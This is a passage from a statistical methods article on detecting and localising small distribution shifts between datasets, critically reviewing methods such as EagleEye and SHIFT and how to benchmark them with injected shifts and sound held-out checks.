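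Clusters need separate treatment because they may involve different features. If one cluster stands out in features 1 and 2 and another in features 3 and 4, a single set of feature weights has to include all four, which adds noise from two irrelevant features to each cluster's neighbourhoods. After finding a cluster's features, the analyst can search for samples again using only those features, and repeat both steps until the selection stops changing.

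The method helps when the shift is faint but visible in the full feature space. In the example above, no new point has an unusual score in 20 features, so there are no queries. For such cases, Springer and Laio suggest looking for features in which already suspected samples stand out, but this search needs calibrating. The chance that ten suspects all fall on the same side of an unrelated feature's median is 1 in 512, so among 782 features we would expect one or two such features by luck. To calibrate the search, the analyst can repeat it with many random groups of ten points and count how often it finds an equally clear separation.

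### Testing the features on the data that chose them

If we choose features because they sharpen a difference, the sharper difference is not independent evidence of a shift. For example, if we split 200 draws from a single normal distribution at their median, the means of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, or nearly 19 standard errors. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the same flaw in the common practice of clustering data and then testing which variables differ between the clusters.

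Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten measured its effect in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026). For each of several settings, they simulated 2,000 datasets and computed ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals for quantities selected using the same data. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value.

| Selected quantity | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
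|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of several estimates | 0.9% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Average in a region chosen by a regression tree | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

Double dipping does little harm when the signal is strong, because the selection is then almost always correct. But shifts confined to few samples and few features usually give weak signals.

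An analyst who applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features can still be overconfident about a feature selected by mistake. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had 0. Corrected 90 per cent intervals for the selected candidate contained its true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

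Springer and Laio detect the shift in the full feature space before they choose any features, so the choice does not affect that test. It does affect a second search in the selected features, because the threshold comes from simulated coin tosses that do not account for the search for features. They call their cross-validation "leakage-safe" because it never counts one held-out query as a neighbour of another. But before cross-validating, they train the weights on all the queries, including the held-out ones, and pruning selects each query because it has too many neighbours from its own dataset. The held-out scores can help in choosing the number of features, but a high score is not evidence of a shift.

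For a clean check, the analyst should split both datasets in half at the start. The analyst uses the first half to find the flagged points, clusters and features, and to set the boundary of a region in those features, then counts the reference and comparison points from the second half that fall inside the region. In the worked example, the region would contain 175 comparison points and 50 reference points from the second half. With no shift, we would expect about 112 of each, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so the excess is still more than 8 standard deviations. The main drawback is that only 125 new points are left for the search.

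This check is valid because the analyst decides which held-out points belong to the region without using their dataset labels. Comparing the features of held-out points inside and outside the region would not be valid. If the region covers low temperatures, for example, the points inside it have low temperatures by definition. Neufeld and colleagues note that sample splitting does not work for differences between clusters, because the analyst has to assign the held-out points to clusters using the same measurements that are then compared.

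To check whether a feature matters, the analyst can use the first half to draw a second region without that feature, then compare the two regions on the second half. The second region should have about the same share of comparison points as the first if the feature is irrelevant, and a smaller share if it is part of the shift.

Swapping the two halves and combining the results recovers some of the lost power. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses this approach, called cross-fitting, with a learned function that distinguishes between two samples. Cross-fitting is valid only if the learning procedure is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the data have little effect on the result. The results of pruning, clustering and choosing a whole number of features can all change abruptly, so a single split is safer here. Alternatively, one can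 shuffle the dataset labels and rerun the whole procedure, including the feature search, many times. This uses all the data, but it tests only whether there is any shift, and it could be slow with many features.

### The electrocardiogram study

Springer and Laio compared heart recordings from PTB-XL+, a public collection whose 782 features include wave heights and the intervals between waves. The recordings came from three machines, the AT-6 C 5.5, CS-12 E and CS-12. Each comparison used two groups of healthy people matched for age and sex, and the method used no information about the machines.

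In comparisons A, B and C, one machine appeared only in the first group, another only in the second, and the third was split about equally between them. Comparison D was the same as C, except that each group also included a few recordings from the machine that was dominant in the other.

The method pruned about 3 to 6 per cent of each group, and the pruned recordings came disproportionately from the machines that differed between the groups. This is evidence that it can find samples affected by a known difference without using information about that difference. But the percentages don't measure how many recordings the machines affected, because pruning removes only the excess.

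With the second group's pruned recordings as queries, the method selected between 120 and 140 features in each comparison. Nobody knows which features the machines affect, so Springer and Laio checked whether similar comparisons gave similar lists. They measured similarity between lists with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

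| Comparisons | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| C and D | 0.86 |
| Other pairs among A, C and D | 0.79–0.80 |
| B with each of the others | 0.24–0.26 |

Two lists of 130 features share about 116 features if their overlap is 0.80, and 52 if it is 0.25. Two random lists would share about 22, an overlap of 0.09. But many heart measurements are closely related, so lists produced by chance fluctuations could overlap more than random ones.

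C and D should give similar lists because they are nearly the same comparison. The design gives no reason to expect A to resemble C and B not to. If the three comparisons cover the three possible pairs of machines, any two share one machine. Perhaps one machine differs from the other two in much the same way, and B compares those two with each other.

Springer and Laio trained three types of diagnostic classifier on the first group and tested them on the second. Pruning improved the results for first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, but worsened them for changes linked to poor blood supply. They conclude that small shifts in the healthy recordings affect classification. But they did not compare pruning with removing the same number of recordings at random, which would also change the results somewhat. The main figure shows the classifier whose results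 changed most, so the typical effect is smaller than the one shown. The supplement gives the results for all three.

The study cannot prove that the machines caused the differences. Springer and Laio acknowledge that body build, electrode placement and recording site could also contribute. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) report in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that the recordings were made between 1989 and 1996, at 51 sites and with 11 types of machine. If some sites used only one type, it would be impossible to separate the effect of the machine from that of the site. Matching on body build would be difficult because height is available for only 32 per cent of recordings and weight for 43 per cent. Height and weight were also recorded more often at the start of the period, and automatic reports became more common towards the end.

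The "healthy" label could also depend on the machine. The recording device produced about 31 per cent of the initial reports, and Wagner and colleagues could confirm that a person had checked the result for only 74 per cent of all recordings. If two machines used different rules for what counts as normal, their healthy recordings could differ even if the patients and measurements were the same.

Recording the same people on two machines in quick succession would best isolate the machine's effect. With the existing data, an analyst could compare different machines at the same site in the same years, and the same machine at different sites. Some patients have more than one recording, so a held-out check would also have to keep all of a patient's recordings in the same half.

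The study is a realistic test with many features, but it does not test a shift confined to few samples and few features. The machines may have affected every recording they made, and the selected features make up about a sixth of the total.

### SHIFT and the errors of a model

If the analyst has a model and correct answers for both datasets, the model's errors can help narrow the search. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed SHIFT for this situation in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* The method first tests whether the model has become much worse in any subgroup, then searches for a small set of variables that explains the decline.

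SHIFT tests separately for declines that come from a change in the inputs and from a change in the relation between inputs and answers. For a change in the relation, let Z_ref(x) be the model's expected loss at x under the reference distribution, and Z_comp(x) its expected loss under the comparison distribution. The analyst chooses a tolerance t, the smallest decline that matters, and a minimum subgroup size. The subgroup that gives the test its best chance contains every x where

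Z_comp(x) − Z_ref(x) > t

SHIFT estimates this subgroup on part of the data and measures the decline on the rest, so that searching for the subgroup does not inflate the measured decline. The test also corrects for errors in the estimated losses.

If SHIFT finds a decline, it considers candidate sets of variables. For a change in the inputs, SHIFT assumes for each candidate that the distribution of the chosen variables changed and that the other inputs still depend on them as before. In the warming room, this is correct when the candidate is temperature, because the thermometer reading follows the temperature. SHIFT tests the null hypothesis that the candidate explains the decline to within the tolerance in every sufficiently large subgroup, and flags the candidate if the test does not reject it.

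A flagged set is therefore one that the tests have not ruled out. If one of the candidates is the true explanation, the chance of wrongly ruling it out is at most 5 per cent in large samples. With little data, the tests rule out few candidates, so they may flag many sets. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected tests are likely to flag more sets than necessary, and leave it to an expert to identify the actual cause.

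In one simulation, the relation between inputs and answers changed only in a subgroup containing about 8 per cent of the data, and the model's overall accuracy fell by 0.5 per cent. SHIFT detected the change in 56 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6 per cent for MMD. Another simulation shifted two input variables, one of which had almost no effect on the model's accuracy. SHIFT flagged only the variable that mattered for accuracy. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and the score-based method of Kulinski and colleagues correctly flagged both, because they look for any changed feature.

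The strongest evidence comes from a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT found a subgroup, 42 per cent of the new patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 per cent. It highlighted the number of emergency department visits most strongly, and the team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for a change in the inputs was no longer significant. The team confirmed this explanation from the hospitals' records, whereas the electrocardiogram study could not confirm its explanation about the machines.

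They also moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7 per cent. SHIFT flagged demographic variables as an explanation. They compared updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using those variables, with retraining it for everyone. Over the whole population, the targeted update had a ROC-AUC of 0.748, against 0.730 for full retraining and 0.692 for the original model. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so there is only weak evidence that targeting works better overall. In a subgroup that full retraining had harmed, the targeted update had a ROC-AUC of 0.664, against 0.418 for full retraining, though both estimates are very uncertain.

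SHIFT starts from the model's errors, so it ignores shifts that do not make the model worse, and it needs correct labels for the new data. It is also limited in how rare a shift it can detect. Every experiment that stated a minimum subgroup size set it at 5 per cent, and Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 data points per subgroup for reasonable statistical power. The subgroups they describe in the insurance and hospital studies contained 51 and 42 per cent of the new data, so the results on real data concern declines that affect many people and are explained by a few variables.

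## Testing the methods on injected shifts

On ordinary data, nobody can check a localisation method's answers against the truth, because no record exists of which rows and columns changed. Researchers sometimes find partial substitutes for such a record. For the heart recordings, Springer and Laio checked whether similar comparisons gave similar lists of features, and Singh and colleagues traced one flagged variable to a difference in how two hospitals had extracted it. But a method with a fixed bias could return the same wrong list every time, and few analysts have access to records that explain a shift.

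Alternatively, an experimenter can draw two datasets from one source, change some rows or columns of one of them, and record the changes. The experimenter then runs the method on the data alone and compares its output with the record. The original data can be simulated or real. The Fish-Head photographs and the tables with corrupted columns are both real data with a deliberate shift added.

### What a sound experiment needs

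A method that flags 250 points in every pair of datasets will look good whenever 250 points have changed, so the experiment also needs control pairs with no shift. One control pair without a false alarm is weak evidence that the method is reliable. A method that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of unchanged pairs has a 57 per cent chance of raising none in 11 pairs. Ruling out a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 unchanged pairs with no false alarms.

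The experimenter should also separately vary the size of the shift (how many points changed) and its strength (how far those points lie from the background). Every method has a limit below which it fails, and testing a single setting won't find it. If the larger groups are also more spread out, the results mix the two effects.

Results near the limit vary a lot between runs, so the whole experiment has to be repeated many times with different random seeds, each giving a new background and a new set of shifted points. Ten or so runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a method selects the right feature in 9 of 11 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 48 to 98 per cent.

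Samples and features need separate scores, because a method can flag the right rows but the wrong columns, and a combined score would not show which part had failed.

### Scores for samples and for features

Suppose the experimenter injects 250 points into a comparison sample of 50,000, and a method flags 300 points, of which 200 are injected. Recall is the share of injected points that the method flags, here 200/250 = 0.8. Purity is the share of flagged points that are injected, here 200/300 = 0.67. Either score is easy to maximise alone. Flagging all 50,250 points gives a recall of 1 and a purity of 0.005, and flagging one injected point gives a purity of 1 and a recall of 0.004.

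Some methods rank the points without flagging any. These can be scored by recall among the top k, which is the share of injected points that appear among the k highest-ranked points. This measure needs no threshold, but it depends on k and cannot reach 1 if there are more than k injected points.

The ROC-AUC uses the whole ranking, which makes it a poor measure of how well a method finds rare shifts. If 500 of 50,000 background points rank above every injected point and the rest rank below, the ROC-AUC is 0.99, yet the top 400 contain no injected points.

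A feature's inclusion frequency is the share of runs in which the method selects it. It should be close to 1 for the altered features and close to 0 for the others. A method can select each altered feature in most runs but get the whole list right less often. If it selects each of five altered features in 90 per cent of runs, independently of the others, it selects all five together in only 59 per cent.

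Jaccard overlap, which Springer and Laio used to compare two lists of heart measurements, can also compare the features a method returns with those that were actually shifted. If five features changed and the method returns four of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Exact recovery is stricter and counts only the runs in which the method returns all the shifted features and no others.

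### The design of *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues (2019) tested shifts in images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They split the images at random and changed only the comparison sample. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, altered images to fool a classifier, or removed some images of one class, using three strengths where that made sense. They changed 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images and tried comparison samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They also included a case with no shift and repeated everything on five random splits.

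A method's score was the share of tests that rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. The table shows the scores for the best method tested, which ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each output of an image classifier.

| Share of images changed | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

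The strength of the shift mattered at least as much. With 10,000 images, the same method detected 54 per cent of the small shifts and all of the large ones.

The smallest share in this design, 10 per cent, is twenty times the shift fraction of the worked example. The score covers only the verdict on whole datasets. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for individual images by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart, then displaying the images it assigned most confidently to the comparison sample and judging them by eye. They knew which images they had changed, so they could have computed recall and purity, but they didn't.

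They also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which they had assumed were split at random. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. An experimenter who had used the official split as a no-shift control would have counted a correct detection as a false alarm. Shuffling the data and splitting it again gives a safer control.

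### The 20-feature benchmark

Springer and Laio built the benchmark that comes closest to testing a small shift in few features. The background has 20 features, numbered from 0, and is a mixture of four normal components that hold 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent of the points. Within a component, the features are independent and have variances between 0.7 and 1.2. The components differ mainly in the first few features, and their means are identical in the last eight. Each dataset has 50,000 background points. Every run used the same settings, with neighbourhoods of up to 400 points.

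In the first experiment, Springer and Laio moved the component with 30 per cent of the points along features 0, 1 and 3 in one dataset. They varied the displacement from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, with 11 seeds at each step. The procedure identified no shift in any run at 0 or 0.05. At 0.1 the three correct features began to appear, along with some wrong ones. There were fewer wrong features at 0.15, and from 0.2 upwards the correct features dominated and the wrong ones almost disappeared.

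The control at 0 is encouraging, but it covers only 11 unchanged pairs. The procedure runs two tests on each pair, one in each direction, and each has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the tests were independent and had exactly that rate, all 11 pairs would pass about a third of the time.

Springer and Laio did not test any other method in this experiment, but a simple comparison of each feature's mean would probably have found the same features. If the component moves by 0.2 in each of the three features, the mean of the whole dataset moves by 0.06 in each. With 50,000 points per dataset, these differences are about 5, 6 and 8 standard errors. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 features is 3, so the comparison would pick out features 0, 1 and 3, usually with no others. If 0.2 is instead the total distance, the differences are 2.9, 3.7 and 4.5 standard errors, and the comparison would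 still find at least two of the three features most of the time. Comparing means can't extract the shifted samples, though, which the procedure also does.

In the second experiment, Springer and Laio added a small cluster to one dataset, near the largest background component, and varied its size from 100 to 500 points in steps of 50. The cluster is compact in features 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Its centre is 1.1 standard deviations from the component's centre in feature 2 and 0.2 to 0.4 in the other four. Its spread is only 0.03 to 0.11 standard deviations, along axes randomly rotated within the five features. In the other 15 features, the injected points follow the background component, shrunk by a factor of 0.7.

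With 100 or 150 injected points, the selected features and the number of pruned points varied widely between seeds. With about 250 or more, the results were stable and the five correct features dominated the selection. The sample score, which is the number of pruned points divided by the number of injected points, averaged about 0.9 with 250 injected points and above 0.95 with 300 or more.

As a baseline, they trained a neural network to tell the two datasets apart using all 20 features, then ranked the comparison points by the posterior odds computed from its output. Recall among the top 400 was low, and they conclude that this ranking does not recover a representative set of the injected points.

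### Problems with the scores and the baseline

The ratio of pruned to injected points doesn't measure whether the pruned points are the injected ones, so a method that pruned 250 random background points would score 1. The procedure also deletes a high-scoring point's neighbours as well as the point itself, and in 20 features many of these neighbours are likely to be background. There is indirect evidence that most runs pruned the right region, since a random set of points would not lead the method to the five correct features. But Springer and Laio knew which points they had injected, so they could have reported recall and purity directly.

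The neural network's score is flawed in a different way because its maximum depends on how many points are injected. It measures recall among the top 400 points, so with 500 injected points even a perfect ranking scores only 0.8, and with 450 the maximum is 0.89. The score therefore cannot be compared across cluster sizes or with the ratio that Springer and Laio report for their own method. A fair comparison would rank the comparison points by their coin-toss scores and compute recall among the top 400 for both methods.

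The network was a weak baseline. It has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, or about 13,000 adjustable weights, and the listed settings include no early stopping or held-out set. In the earlier calculation for a cluster of 250 points, fitting the region perfectly lowers the total training loss by about 74. By the same rule of thumb, 13,000 weights could lower it by about 6,500 by fitting noise. If the network ranks the points on which it trained, the background points it has memorised can fill the top of the list. Grosso and colleagues recommend classifiers with standard safeguards against such overfitting when anomalies make up a large share of the data, but here they make up between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

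Springer and Laio introduce the network as a version of the classifier two-sample test but use it only to rank points. They did not report whether its accuracy on held-out data beat chance, and they did not run MMD or the energy distance on either experiment. The dilution argument makes it likely that standard versions of these tests would miss 250 points in 50,000, but the benchmark did not test this. The benchmark also leaves out methods designed for local shifts, such as SPARKER, the random-walk test and model-based localisation with a random forest. They acknowledge that their comparison is not exhaustive and suggest direct estimators of the density ratio for future comparisons.

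The list of five features is also incomplete. Because the experimenters shrank the cluster in the other 15 features, it differs from the background in all 20. Leaving the 15 out of the answer is reasonable because the difference in any one of them is slight, but together they help the method a great deal. If the factor of 0.7 applies to the standard deviations, the shrinking raises the density at the cluster's centre by a factor of (1/0.7)¹⁵, or about 210.

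In a rough calculation for a cluster of 250, a typical injected point has about 75 other injected points among its 350 nearest neighbours in all 20 features, which makes the comparison sample's share nearly 4 standard deviations too high. Without the shrinkage it would have about 15, and the excess would be less than one standard deviation. The search would then have almost no signal to start from, as in the example of a cluster that was compact in three features and ordinary in the other 17. The limit of about 250 points probably depends heavily on the shrinkage, and is likely to be higher for shifts that leave the other features alone.

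### EagleEye in three dimensions

The clusters of 50, 300 and 900 points that illustrated EagleEye's steps come from one larger test. Springer and colleagues made two datasets of 50,000 points in three dimensions, mostly uniform background. They put seven normally distributed clusters, 2,750 points in all, into the comparison sample and three into the reference sample. Unlike those for the 20-feature benchmark, the published results here include how many injected points survive each step, so recall and purity can be calculated by division. These are the scores of the final sets for the seven clusters.

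| Points injected | Points in final set | Recall | True purity | Estimated purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 93 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 211 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 308 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 537 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 700 | 688 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 900 | 1,072 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all seven clusters, the final sets contain 93 per cent of the injected points at a purity of 86 per cent. The first step alone has almost perfect recall, but its purity is only 55 to 69 per cent because of the halo. Pruning raises purity to between 88 and 99 per cent, but recall falls to between 65 and 75 per cent for every cluster except the smallest.

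The ratio of pruned to injected points can be misleading because pruning also removes background points. For the cluster of 900, pruning removed 669 points, a ratio of 0.74, but only 588 of them were injected, a recall of 0.65. For the cluster of 50, the ratio was 1.04, so some of the pruned points must have been background points. The gaps between ratio and recall are modest here, but the data is three-dimensional, and background points mix with the cluster much less in three dimensions than in 20.

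The estimated purity was within 0.05 of the true purity for all seven clusters in the comparison sample. It was less accurate for one of the three clusters in the reference sample, where EagleEye looks for gaps in the comparison sample. That cluster had 100 injected points, and the final set for it had 146 points, 99 of them injected. The true purity was therefore 0.68, but the estimate was 0.85. This estimate implies about 22 background points when there were 47, a much larger error than the random variation in a count of 22.

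The test varies the size of the clusters but hardly varies their density at the centre. Springer and colleagues scaled the clusters' covariance matrices by successive integers, so the cluster of 900 points has seven times the variance of the cluster of 50 and fills about 18 times the volume. It also has 18 times as many points, so its central density is almost the same. In the other five clusters, the central density is between 0.7 and 0.95 times that of the smallest. The high recall at 50 points is impressive for a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, but you can't tell from the table how faint a cluster of a given size can become before EagleEye misses it. Springer and colleagues examine the effects of scale, placement, data volume and the number of dimensions in separate sensitivity analyses.

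### A 0.3 per cent signal in simulated collisions

The second test of EagleEye uses the LHC Olympics data, which physicists simulated for a public challenge to imitate particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Most events follow known physics, but some contain a heavy new particle that decays into sprays of other particles. Springer and colleagues mixed these signal events into a comparison sample of 500,000, at fractions of 2, 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, and described each event by eight features. According to them, the best unsupervised methods get much worse below 0.3 per cent.

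They report the purity of the final sets and the ratio S/√B, where S and B are the numbers of signal and background events in each set. S and B can be calculated from these two figures. At 0.3 per cent, a purity of 0.54 and a ratio of 5.63 give 27 signal events and 23 background events. The other counts in the table are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Signal fraction | Signal events present | Signal events in final sets | Recall | True purity | Estimated purity |
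|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,500 | 27 | 2% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | about 350 | 14% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2% | 10,000 | about 5,700 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At the lowest fraction, EagleEye identified 50 events out of half a million, and more than half of them were signal. A physicist could find this very useful, since the events point to a region worth studying with more data. It would be much less useful to an analyst who wanted to remove every corrupted row from a dataset, because 98 per cent of them would remain. The number of signal events identified rises from 27 to about 350 when the number present grows by only two thirds, which also indicates that 0.3 per cent is close to the limit of the method on these data.

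Small counts explain most of the error in the estimated purity. The region with an estimated purity of 0.07 and a true purity of 0.41 held 11 signal and 16 background events, but the estimate implies about 25 background events. A count of 25 has a standard deviation of 5, so an error of 9 is not very unusual. With hundreds or thousands of events, the estimates were within 0.03 of the true purity.

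Springer and colleagues compare EagleEye with CATHODE, which models the density of the background with a neural network. CATHODE reached a ratio of about 5.7 at 0.3 per cent, almost the same as EagleEye's 5.63. The comparison is only approximate because CATHODE searches only within a chosen range of the events' combined mass, where most of the signal should lie, and its published signal fractions refer to that range. EagleEye searched the full data without this prior knowledge. On the other hand, EagleEye's threshold was the one that roughly maximised the estimated purity.

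### Detecting a change and naming what changed

A method can have excellent scores for the global verdict and poor scores for localisation. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, dated September 2026, measured this gap in a simulation with five categories, two of which drift. The method flags each category that accounts for more than 40 per cent of the total.

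| Points per dataset | Runs with exactly the right pair | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 0.99 |

With 500 points, the global test has a power of about 99 per cent, according to a standard approximation. In nearly four runs out of ten, an engineer would therefore have received a correct warning of a shift but an incorrect list of what had shifted.

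The test adds up the evidence from all five categories, so the total is still large enough to detect the shift when chance weakens one of them. But a category is named only if its own share is above the cutoff, and the shares vary from sample to sample. The wrong lists usually included one of the two true categories. Their average overlap with the true pair was about 0.44 at 500 points, which fits a mixture of lists with only one of the two categories (overlap 0.5) and lists with one right category and one wrong one (0.33).

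The reported percentages should be read with some caution. The average of 2.4 named categories is impossible, and the power of the global test against a weaker drift, with 1,000 points per dataset, is reported as 69 per cent, while the standard approximation gives 96. The conclusion that localisation takes more data than detection does not depend on these figures, since Donoho and Jin proved a version of it for sparse mixtures. Five categories is also an easy case compared with the worked example, which has 20 continuous features and millions of places where a shift could be.

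### How well compact clusters represent real shifts

Grosso and colleagues describe anomaly detection problems by the fraction of anomalous points and by separability, the accuracy of a classifier trained on correct labels to tell anomalous points from normal ones. Both require knowing which points are anomalous, so they can be computed only for injected or labelled shifts. Problems are hardest when both are low. Grosso and colleagues expect these problems to become more common as reference models improve, because better models already account for the signals that are easy to separate.

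The 20-feature cluster is rare but very easy to separate from the background. In its five features, the region that holds nine tenths of the cluster would contain well under one background point per dataset. An analyst who knew the five features could find about two dozen cluster points with EagleEye, which flags a point whose 21 nearest neighbours all come from the comparison sample. The benchmark is therefore a good test of searching for features, but not of finding new points that lie among old ones.

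In three dimensions, EagleEye recovered all 50 points of a compact cluster that made up 0.1 per cent of the data. In the collision data, it recovered 2 per cent of a signal three times as common, because that signal is spread over several regions of a dense background. The fraction of shifted points alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a method will find them, and a limit such as "250 points in 50,000" applies only to clusters of similar shape.

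Compact clusters are a fair model of some real shifts. A new defect from one machine, or a burst of automated traffic, may produce many nearly identical rows. An ageing sensor moves a large share of the points slightly, which is closer to the displaced component. The choice of shift can also determine which method performs best: SPARKER detected rare clusters in the tail far better than MMD but did much worse when an entire cluster narrowed. Injecting a compact group favours a method designed around neighbourhoods, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it. In the 20-feature benchmark, the largest neighbourhood, at 400 points, is also close to the cluster sizes. A more demanding test would include shifts on which the method should fail.

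The simulated backgrounds are also simpler than real ones. Their features are independent within each component, their rows are independent, and no values are missing. The 782 heart measurements are closely related to one another, and the method selected at least 120 of them in every comparison, rather than five. Springer and Laio did not inject a known small shift into the heart recordings, although the dataset would allow it. They could split one machine's recordings into two random halves, add 100 recordings from another machine to one half, and compute recall and purity from the machine labels. This would keep the real relations between the features, and it would still be known which recordings had been added.

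Random halves are also a limited test because they are more alike than two datasets collected at different times. In the gas-sensor data of Kulinski and colleagues, natural drift set off the standard alarm in every trial, whether or not they had attacked a sensor. An analyst comparing one month with the next should first run the method on two months without a known fault, record how much it flags, and then inject the shift into the second month.
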